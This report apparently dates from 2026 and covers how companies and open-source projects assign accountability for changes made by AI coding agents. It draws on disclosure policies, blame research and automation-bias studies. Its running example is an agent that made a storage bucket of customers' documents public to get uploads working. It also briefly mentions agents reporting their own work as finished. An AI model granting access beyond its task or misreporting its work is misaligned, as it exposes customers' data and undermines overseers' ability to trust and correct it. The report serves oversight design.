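The Linux kernel's disclosure rule changed twice within about six months. The documentation that shipped with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026 called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the exact model version.

In July, the maintainer Christian Brauner asked why anyone needed so much detail. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied on the mailing list with two reasons he remembered from earlier discussions. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the code that model might have tainted. If a model tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw, they could find other code written with it. He would not predict whether the detail would prove useful for either purpose.

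Brauner objected that naming models gave free advertising to proprietary software companies and added little information. Layton (2026), in *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, wanted to drop the tag because contributors followed the rule unevenly and nobody had a clear purpose for the data. But Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior maintainer, wanted a signal that a patch needed a different kind of review, though he didn't care about statistics or model names. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that by then at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

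The Linux kernel developers first compromised on a generic tag, and in September the documentation required only "Assisted-by: LLM". In October they dropped the requirement, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. The change was narrower than the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) suggests. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a passage from the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but they want this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent changelog. The current policy also still links to the companion guidelines, under which contributors should be open about their tools.

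The new arrangement gives Kroah-Hartman his signal but makes it much harder to trace AI-assisted code later. The personal blog LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, it will be difficult to tell whether an AI tool introduced them. The objection is fair, although a determined investigator could search the mailing-list archives.

A company has more use for tracing an agent's changes than the kernel's developers apparently do. If the postmortem on the leak found that the agent tends to fix permission errors by granting access to everyone, the team would urgently want a list of every other change that agent had made. A company can also keep this record easily, since a pull request's description normally stays attached to the change, and naming a vendor in a private codebase doesn't give it publicity.

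Other projects are divided on whether contributors should disclose AI use. In the follow-up survey, 48.8% of policies required disclosure, 4.6% explicitly did not, and the rest gave no guidance. The Deno project, which develops a system for running JavaScript programs, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request. It promises not to penalise AI use but rejects pull requests if it suspects that someone has hidden it. The ClickHouse database project does not require disclosure because it considers AI "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard". The project behind Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to remove tags that credit a language model as co-author and to take full ownership of every line.

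ClickHouse's comparison to a keyboard is weak for agents that work alone for hours, because they can make decisions a keyboard can't, such as choosing access rules. The Requests rule is sensibly meant to stop a contributor from sharing the blame with a tool, but a policy can make one person fully accountable and still record what the tool did.

Vague wording weakens many disclosure rules. Hora and Robbes found policies that require disclosure only when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", and leave the contributor to decide what those words mean. Policy wording is also easy to misread. Hora and Robbes list Electron, a framework for desktop apps, among the projects that require disclosure, although its policy only encourages it. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), which included a survey of open-source contributors, found general agreement that projects need clearer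 disclosure guidelines. Some respondents seemed to find disclosure a burden unless it brought a clear benefit. A company can provide that benefit by making sure that reviewers use disclosures to decide what to check, and never to mark down the engineers who make them.

### What the signer must have done

More policies require human involvement than assign accountability. In the follow-up survey, 67.3% of policies required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, reviewing and testing the code, but only 43.4% made the contributor accountable for the code. None stated that accountability was unnecessary.

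Projects differ widely in how well they expect contributors to understand their changes. The Ghostty terminal project tells people not to contribute if they can't explain, without the help of AI tools, what their changes do and how they interact with the wider system. Gemini Voyager accepts contributors who do not fully understand every line their agent produced. Ghostty's standard suits the storage bucket, because the delegating engineer could not have explained why anyone on the internet could read it, but it would be excessive for a throwaway script.

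Empirical's *Guidelines for AI-Assisted Development* assign each agent-written contribution a "human manager", whose username must appear in the commit messages. The manager must fully understand the code and review it themselves before asking anyone else to. Under the project's effort-balance rule, the manager should also put in more effort than they ask of reviewers.

The rule exists because an agent makes a large change easy to produce but not to check. In their study of firms, Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after agents came into use. In the storage-bucket example, the delegating engineer typed one line and then asked a colleague to read an entire change. Under Empirical's rule, the reviewer could have sent the change back.

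Nobody can measure effort reliably, and an engineer might spend a day refining prompts without reading the result. Kilo Code, an AI coding project, instead limits the number of open pull requests, generally to three per contributor. This rule is easier to enforce because anyone can count pull requests, but three of them can still contain a great deal of unread code.

A rule may work better if it specifies what the effort should produce. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries, and few treated AI authorship as a reason in itself to reject a change. They were more willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project and evidence beyond the automated tests, and if its author answered questions and someone would look after the code once it had merged. When these conditions aren't met, reviewers are left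 with work that the researchers call "reviewability debt". The findings come from self-reports and answers to hypothetical scenarios, so reviewers under real pressure may be less careful. But a reviewer can see from a pull request whether it meets these conditions, and can't see how much effort went into it.

Policies also need to cover who answers the reviewer's questions. In the follow-up survey, 27.8% of policies forbade AI-written comments and discussion, twice the share that permitted them. Some projects with such bans welcome AI-written code. Who writes the replies matters for accountability because, if an agent drafts them all, the reviewer learns nothing about whether the person submitting the change understands it.

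### When to require a second person

Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, requires contributors to discuss significant changes with the team and get approval before submitting them. Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, closes a new contributor's pull request if a language model wrote most of it with little human input. Under the kernel's companion guidelines, contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the patch, and each maintainer may ask for extra testing or reject the patch.

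These rules are based on the size of the change, the contributor's standing and the amount of generated text. None of them would reliably have caught the public bucket, which took only a few lines and came from an established employee. A company would do better to base its rules on what a change can affect. Cheong and colleagues point out that agents make ethical choices that look like implementation details, such as how long to keep users' data or whether to write personal data to logs. They advise teams to decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a human. Those choices should include who can read customers' documents.

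The second person should also have the right knowledge, which isn't the same as seniority. A junior member of the platform team who works with cloud permissions every day would probably have spotted the public bucket sooner than a senior engineer who had never configured one. Seniority matters more when someone has to accept a known risk, such as keeping a bucket public because it holds images for the company's website.

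People judge their own AI-assisted work generously, which makes a second reader more necessary. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, respondents worried about other people's AI-generated code but were not significantly worried about their own.

### What follows a breach

Open-source projects mostly respond to bad AI contributions by refusing them. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures in the policies they read. Closing pull requests with little or no review made up 48.4% of these, banning or blocking users 20.8%, and disallowing fully autonomous agents 13.8%. Ghostty blocks people who submit bad AI-generated work from contributing again, and keeps a public list of them that other projects may use.

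Public shaming would be a poor way for an employer to enforce its rules, because engineers who expect it will hide their use of agents. The company will then lose the information it needs after a failure. Sending work back is more useful, because it takes up the author's time without putting their job at risk. A company should reserve discipline for dishonesty and for people who keep breaking rules they know about. The rules must also apply to managers, since an engineer may have skipped a review because a manager left no time for it.

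A little evidence suggests that written rules make a difference. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that adopting explicit AI policies was associated with more disclosure, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. Projects that write a policy may also be tightening their practices in other ways, so the policy may explain only part of these differences.

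### A specimen policy for the storage-bucket team

The following rules would fit on one page. They are for a company that wants to keep using coding agents and whose platform team controls deployment.

1. *The engineer who starts an agent is the accountable owner of its change. The reviewer answers separately for the approval.* After the leak, the records listed an author, an assigner and an approver but no owner. The second sentence follows uv's policy and keeps the reviewer from relying on the owner's care.

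2. *Before starting the agent, the owner writes down what the change must not do. If the task could affect access rules or customers' data, the owner also approves a plan.* "Files must stay private" would have taken seconds to type. A plan involves the owner before the agent writes any code, as responsible charge would require.

3. *The owner reads the whole change and reviews it before asking anyone else to. The owner answers reviewers' questions personally, without an agent's help.* This combines Empirical's self-review with Ghostty's test of understanding. An owner who can't explain a setting has found the place to look harder.

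4. *The pull request names the agent and model, and states what the agent did, how the owner tested the result and what remains untested.* Reviewers can then direct their attention, and the team can trace an agent's other changes if it discovers a pattern of faults. "Nobody has tested whether a stranger can download a file" would have been a hard sentence to write without stopping to test it.

5. *Changes to access rules go in a separate pull request, and someone who knows cloud permissions must approve them. No tool may approve them automatically.* The dangerous lines sat in a larger change to the upload code, where a reviewer could easily skim past them.

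6. *The deployment system refuses public buckets. Only the head of the platform team may grant an exception, in writing and with an end date.* This is the one rule that still works when everybody is tired. It also moves some of the responsibility to the team that can prevent this kind of leak across the whole company.

7. *Agents may not merge changes, or send messages in an engineer's name.* Colleagues need to know whether a person is vouching for the work. The platform team should enforce this through the agents' permissions, because an agent may ignore an instruction.

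8. *A reviewer may return a change unread if it doesn't meet these rules. Managers must allow time for review when they set targets, and may not penalise anyone for returning a change.* The first part is a workable form of the effort-balance rule. Without the second, a reviewer with a long queue would rarely use it.

9. *Honest mistakes go to a blameless postmortem. Hiding an agent's involvement, or claiming to have read code unread, is a disciplinary matter, and the person concerned gets a hearing first.* The delegating engineer and the reviewer in the example were careless but hid nothing, so they would explain themselves in the postmortem. The rule gives engineers a reason to be candid about the next mistake.

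10. *The team reviews these rules every three months and after any serious failure.* Projects had already revised 51% of the AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, most of them less than a year old. A rule written for one generation of agents may be too strict or too lax for the next.

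## Checking that the person held responsible had real control

The specimen policy makes whoever starts an agent the accountable owner of its change, so somebody has to explain every change. But punishing the owner would be unfair if they could not have prevented the harm. Suppose the storage-bucket company required its engineers to use agents, expected each to run ten at once, and let another team set the agents' permissions. The engineer whose agent opened the bucket would still be the owner, although other people had made most of the decisions that mattered.

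### How blame reaches the nearest operator

The best-known account of this problem is Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Car makers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator is the crumple zone and takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. She argues that this happens when designers, managers and software share control of a system but responsibility stays with the person closest to the failure.

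One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Other valves, left closed after a routine test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that happened to be full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

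Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they were not its only cause. The clogging had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also been under orders to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and an Associated Press report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. Even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems, wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

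Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. But the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

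French investigators listed training and the system's feedback among the causes, along with the crew's responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN report did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that aviation rules helped put the pilots in this position. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if the pilot is badly placed to do so. Policies for coding agents can have the same effect. When an agent returns its change for review, it has handed over as intended, and a rule giving the human "full responsibility" then applies no matter how little time that person has to check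 the change.

Elish studies how American culture assigns blame, not who is legally liable, and her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage. Her cases show that operators can be blamed even when official reports record other causes, but they can't show how often this happens or what readers concluded from the headlines.

She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed its software and manufacturer, not the technicians who operated it. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no way of seeing the malfunction. Operators therefore seem most exposed to blame when news breaks before anyone has investigated and when they knew at the time that something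 was wrong.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies to test whether people blame the human more than the machine. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes, and either driver could be a human or a machine. In the first study, 786 Americans each read about one combination and rated both drivers' blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

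When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received most of the blame, whether human or machine. But when the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to step in, and one was a human and the other a machine, participants rated the human about 17 points higher. The case most like an engineer supervising an agent had a machine driving and a human supervising. For that case, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a preprint of the research by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), reports average scores of 73 for the human and 57 for the machine. When machines filled both roles and behaved in exactly the same way, each scored about 68. Having a human supervisor seems to take some of the blame off the machine.

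The human still received more blame than the machine in later studies, but the gap fell from 17 points to about 11 when Awad and Levine presented the crashes as newspaper articles, and to 2.6 when they repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. The 2.6-point gap is a better guide than the 17-point gap to how the public would react.

People don't favour machines in general. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. But the study compared self-driving cars with human drivers, so there was no human supervisor to share the blame.

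People also seem reluctant to excuse a supervisor who was poorly placed to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people to read about a car that drove itself for a long time and then suddenly required its driver to take over. In some versions the driver was paying attention, and in others he or she was reading the news, looking for a podcast or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but didn't hold them any less responsible, even when their minds had wandered unintentionally. They blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and the researchers didn't tell them how badly people supervise over long periods, so better-informed judges might be more lenient.

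Two studies from 2026 come closer to the work of coding agents. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The engineer in the storage-bucket example also set a goal and left the method to the agent, so people who judged the same way would blame the agent more than the engineer.

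In another of their experiments, the story also included the AI's developer. Participants then saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI as less of one. A description of the leak that mentions only the people named on the pull request may therefore make them look more responsible than a fuller description would.

An agent can't be sued or disciplined, so any blame people assign to it has to shift to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors, each judging two of four cases. In one of the four, an AI system deleted a business's important data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's provider, its user and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked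 them to divide the fault again.

One juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. When the AI was removed from the list, this juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell even though the AI was its own product. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Part of this was arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user or the victim in 27% of the judgments. All the jurors had university degrees and decided alone, so real juries might behave differently.

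Engineers didn't judge a colleague in any of these experiments, but the results suggest that the people investigating a leak shouldn't rely on their first impression of who was to blame.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

The car experiments resemble a real case. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a person. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish reports that the car would probably have stopped in time if those features had been active. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was looking down until moments before the impact.

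Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and a county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal charges. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She bore some of the blame, since police said she had been streaming a television programme, and she could have watched the road instead. But other people had decided to drive without the Volvo's automatic braking, which left her attention as the last safeguard. The criminal case punished her but none of the people who had removed an earlier chance to prevent the death.

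*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an ethical analysis, argues that the state may blame someone for failing to intervene only if it could really have expected that person to foresee the danger and prevent it. This is because a conviction publicly labels someone a wrongdoer, and the label should be true. Under this principle, the state could blame the Tempe driver for watching television, but not for failing to react faster than an attentive person could.

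### When nobody had enough control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". As Farrag and Saber summarise his argument, an operator who can't fully predict what a system will do doesn't meet the usual conditions for being responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Elish complements this argument by describing how the nearest operator may absorb the responsibility that such a gap leaves unassigned.

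The gap is probably narrower for coding agents than it appears. In the storage-bucket example, an engineer who knows that agents take shortcuts could predict that one told only to get uploads working might grant too much access. Knowing the kind of failure to expect is enough to justify a precaution, even though nobody could have predicted the exact lines the agent wrote.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a different problem, caused by a lack of time rather than unpredictability. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to understand that decision in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists when someone has merged or deployed a change but nobody had both authority over that decision and the capacity to understand it.

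Suppose a reviewer has three hours a day for reviews and needs half an hour to understand a typical change. That reviewer can properly check six changes a day. If the team's agents produce eighteen, each gets ten minutes. The reviewer still has the authority to approve them but not enough time to understand them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". When something fails, the reviewer points to the automated tests, which may rely on the agent's own report that it finished the work.

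They offer a theoretical argument without data. They claim that adding automated tests makes matters worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. This is plausible for tests that only inform a reviewer, but it doesn't apply to a deployment system that refuses public buckets, because that works even if nobody reads the change.

Cheong and colleagues leave open whether approving a large agent-written pull request amounts to meaningful control, and advise teams to keep agent-written pull requests small enough to review. Romanchuk and Bondar think better tools and training can only postpone the problem. In their view, a company must choose between limiting the number of changes, making someone responsible for a whole batch or system, and letting software approve changes while the company accepts liability for the results.

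All three options are decisions for people with power over how the team works. Perhaps nobody could have understood all eighteen changes, but somebody decided to run that many agents with a single reviewer. That person had the authority to make the decision and could easily have understood its consequences.

### Choices made before the task began

The best defence of strict ownership rules is that an engineer who chose the agent, granted its permissions and decided how many to run at once had control when making those choices. Similarly, drivers who have been drinking can't excuse a crash by blaming slow reactions, because they chose to drive in that state. Many participants in Beckers and colleagues' study reasoned this way, saying that the driver had chosen to use a partly automated car and should have expected it to fail.

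The defence works only against people who made those choices. In many companies a manager chooses the tool and sets the pace, while a platform team sets the permissions, so by the same reasoning the manager and the platform team are responsible. That reasoning also applies to the managers at Three Mile Island who kept the reactor running despite the clogging, and to whoever at Uber decided to run the car without the Volvo's automatic braking.

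Vendors make early choices too, and some accept more responsibility for them than others. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* contrasts two companies' responses to crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when its self-driving car hit a bus. After a fatal crash involving its Autopilot, Tesla emphasised that customers had to assume "control and responsibility".

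Decisions made when setting up an agent give an engineer only limited control over what it does later. An engineer who grants an agent access to the company's cloud settings in January may not know that the vendor will replace the underlying model in June. The engineer can fairly answer for granting more access than the task needed, but not for every later use of that access.

### Four questions about control

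A company can check whether someone had real control by asking four questions about each decision that person made or could have made.

1. *Could the person have foreseen this kind of failure?* They need not have predicted the exact fault. What matters is what a competent person in their position would have expected, given what they knew at the time.

2. *Could they have seen it in time?* The information must have been available to them before the harm occurred, and they must have had enough time to understand it.

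3. *Could they have stopped it?* They needed the authority and the technical means to reject the change, limit the agent or shut it down.

4. *Could they have refused the arrangement without penalty?* A right to refuse means little if using it would damage someone's pay, promotion or standing in the team.

If all four answers are yes, the owner can fairly face consequences for a careless decision. If any of the first three is no, the company should look for an earlier decision that the owner did control, and for other people who had more control. If only the fourth is no, whoever imposed the arrangement should take much of the responsibility. The owner still has a duty to explain what happened in every case, because the answers affect only what the company may fairly do to the owner afterwards.

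The questions are about what a person could have done, because a test that excused everyone who failed to notice a problem would reward people for not looking. Awad and Levine raise a similar worry that some drivers may stop correcting a car's errors if they learn that the car will be blamed for them.

Farrag and Saber explain that Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Competence and training help an overseer foresee and recognise a failure, and authority allows them to stop it. Neither article gives the overseer a right to refuse the job.

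Most software teams have no such duty, because the Act doesn't generally class coding tools as high-risk. A company could still choose to apply the standard before naming an accountable owner.

### Applying the questions to the storage-bucket leak

The table applies the four questions to the six parties.

| Party | Foresee it? | See it in time? | Stop it? | Refuse without penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
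| Delegating engineer | Yes, knew the bucket held customers' documents | Yes, in a plan or in the finished change | Yes, by rejecting the access rule | Unclear, since the manager wanted more output |
| Reviewer | Yes, if they understood what the settings file controlled | Yes, but only by reading a file they skimmed | Yes, by withholding approval | Unclear, since the manager had set aside no extra time for review |
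| On-call engineer | No, had never seen the change | No, the alarm came eleven days later | Only what remained of the leak | No, the rota required a response |
| Platform team | Yes, public buckets are a well-known risk | Didn't need to see this change to block it | Yes, by banning public buckets | Probably, since it set the permissions |
| Manager | Partly, could expect hurried reviews | Could have noticed that reviewers were short of time | Partly, by slowing the pace | Depends on who set the manager's own targets |
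| Tool vendor | Partly, could expect agents to grant too much access | No, not in this customer's code | Partly, through default safeguards | Yes, it chose to sell the tool |

The on-call engineer should face no consequences for the leak. The repair took an hour, which is not clearly too long for tracing an unfamiliar fault at three in the morning.

In this version of the story, the delegating engineer is not a moral crumple zone. Even under pressure to deliver, they had time to ask for a plan or write a fuller instruction, so the uncertain answer to the fourth question is only a weak excuse. The engineer described at the start of this section, who had to run ten agents with permissions that another team had set, would have a much stronger excuse.

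The platform team had at least as much control as the engineer and, unlike the engineer, had no queue of reviews to get through. Investigators who looked only at the pull request would overlook the team.

The manager had real but less direct control, so it is fairer to hold the manager responsible for the conditions of the review than for the leak itself. If the manager's superiors set the targets, they share that responsibility.

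The vendor could not have seen the change, but it could have designed the agent to ask before making anything public. Whether it should have done so depends partly on how often its agents make this mistake, which the vendor is better placed to know than any one customer.

The answers would change if an ops agent had opened the bucket directly. The engineer who started the agent would have had no pull request to read, so they could not have seen or stopped the change in time. The company would have to ask who had given the agent permission to change access rules on a live system, and whether that person could have refused.

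Hindsight can distort some of the answers. Once customers' files have leaked, it seems that everyone should have expected the public bucket. A team can reduce this problem by asking the questions when it assigns an owner, before anything has gone wrong. If an answer is no, the team still has time to narrow the agent's permissions, reduce the number of changes or choose a different owner.

The most doubtful "yes" in the table is that the reviewer could have seen the public setting in time. If most competent reviewers would have missed it under the same conditions, the answer is closer to no.

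## Why reviewers miss an agent's mistakes

If most competent reviewers would have missed the public bucket, it makes little sense to blame the miss on one person's failing. Decades before coding agents existed, psychologists began testing how often people miss such things, mostly in simulated cockpits. Software researchers have since run several experiments with code.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what nothing flagged

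Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following an automated system's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Skitka defines the two in much the same way in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies. In both cases the person could have found the truth from another source, such as the gauges for a pilot or the code for a reviewer.

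The reviewer in the storage-bucket example arguably made both errors. A pull request is in effect a recommendation to merge, and the reviewer accepted one that contained a bad access rule. The reviewer also missed a danger that the passing tests did not flag.

A reviewer can avoid many commission errors by questioning each thing the agent proposes. Omission errors are harder to avoid, because the reviewer has to think of problems that the agent didn't mention and the tests didn't detect.

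### Evidence from simulated flight

The psychologist Linda Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center on a long series of automation studies. In one, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep the aircraft on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

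Half the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it almost two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

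The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. Afterwards, they estimated that its instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Too high an opinion of the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed it. An engineer who says that agents make plenty of mistakes may likewise keep approving their changes.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 routine ones. The experiment suggests that people supervising a useful system will do worst in the few cases where it fails, which are the cases they are there to catch. Given the overall gain, it is not a reason to remove automation.

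These were students earning course credit, but *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The paper also finds complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone does not cure it. Most code reviewers have such competing tasks, since they fit reviews around their own work.

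### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Companies name accountable owners partly because they hope that people who expect to be questioned will take more care. If they don't, the company knows whom to ask after a failure, but naming an owner won't have helped prevent it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again using students and a flight simulation. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance. Commission errors came partly from not considering other information and partly from believing that the aid had better judgement.

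Both kinds of accountability gave the students a reason to catch the aid's mistakes. Many software teams instead hold reviewers accountable for how long pull requests wait. Nothing in this result suggests that this would make reviewers read more carefully, and it could easily make them read less carefully.

In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in computerised cockpits. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

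That second finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers noticed the pattern when they analysed the data afterwards and had not randomly assigned which pilots would feel accountable. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

The two experiments may have had different results because airline pilots already answer for every flight, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Students in a laboratory normally have nothing at stake, so having to justify their performance changes a great deal. Accountability may also have helped the pilots, but by too little for the study to detect.

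Code reviewers fall somewhere between the two groups. They are professionals, but many have never had to explain an approval, so expecting to be questioned might make a real difference to them. This is uncertain. Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that there is surprisingly little research on how accountability works with modern technology, and that it is unclear whether the older findings still apply.

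Research on accountability in code review relies mostly on what developers say. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Alami, Jensen and Ernst based on interviews and simulated reviews. The study found that review by colleagues can turn one person's responsibility into a shared one, and that using a language model as the reviewer disrupts this because author and reviewer are no longer accountable to each other. An author may care what a colleague thinks of their code, and the colleague may care about having let a bug through, but a model has no such stake in the result.

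On this evidence, a company has some reason to expect accountability to improve reviews if reviewers know beforehand what they will have to answer for, including the mistakes they let through. Adding an owner's name to a form probably isn't enough. If the pilots' sense of accountability did make them more careful, a team would do better to ask about ordinary approvals from time to time, for instance by picking one a week for its reviewer to explain. Accountability also doesn't give reviewers more time, so it won't fix what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review.

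Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots in their study described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer who never checked the access rules might just as sincerely remember checking them. Under the specimen policy, reviewers can be disciplined for claiming to have read code they have not read. A company investigating a failure under that rule should look for evidence of deliberate dishonesty, not just a wrong recollection.

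### What an AI-written review does to a reviewer's attention

Many teams now have an AI tool review a change before a person does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed short programs in which the researchers had planted 48 faults. The study compared 72 reviews. The developers did a third of them from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4 (a leading model at the time), and a third starting from a review that listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

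Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who started from scratch. But the typical review in each group found half of the planted faults. GPT-4's own reviews had listed 42% of these faults on average, so the developers who started from them added few that GPT-4 had missed. One fault it missed was in a program for converting numbers, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

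The additional issues GPT-4 found were less serious than the planted faults. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two other developers gave GPT-4's extra findings an average of 1.6 and the planted faults 2.2. GPT-4's reviews also narrowed where people looked. Developers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly in places GPT-4 had already pointed to. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews also saved no time and felt no more confident than those who started from scratch.

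*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a caution against trusting AI-written reviews too much. The experiment supports that caution, with some reservations. Most of the planted faults concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or overly long functions, and only 22% of those in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs made the software behave wrongly. So "more serious" in this study seldom meant anything like exposing customers' files. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

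AI reviewers have become much better since GPT-4. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked AI agents to review them. The best agent named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from a best of 47.7% five months earlier.

Better AI reviews should produce better results even if people only copy them. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who received a complete list of the planted faults kept nearly all of it, so their final reviews usually contained every fault. Developers who received a mediocre AI review relied on it in the same way, so it didn't help them.

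An AI reviewer that finds 72% of bugs still misses 28%, and a person who looks only where it has looked will miss most of those too. Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that can't be understood from the changed lines alone. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on private code from a large company, where such bugs were more common. Agents also sometimes accepted a misleading description of the change. The public bucket might have been a hard case for them, since it's normal to make a bucket public if it holds images for a website, and a reviewer would have to know that this one held customers' documents.

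### Labels, rank and complexity

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

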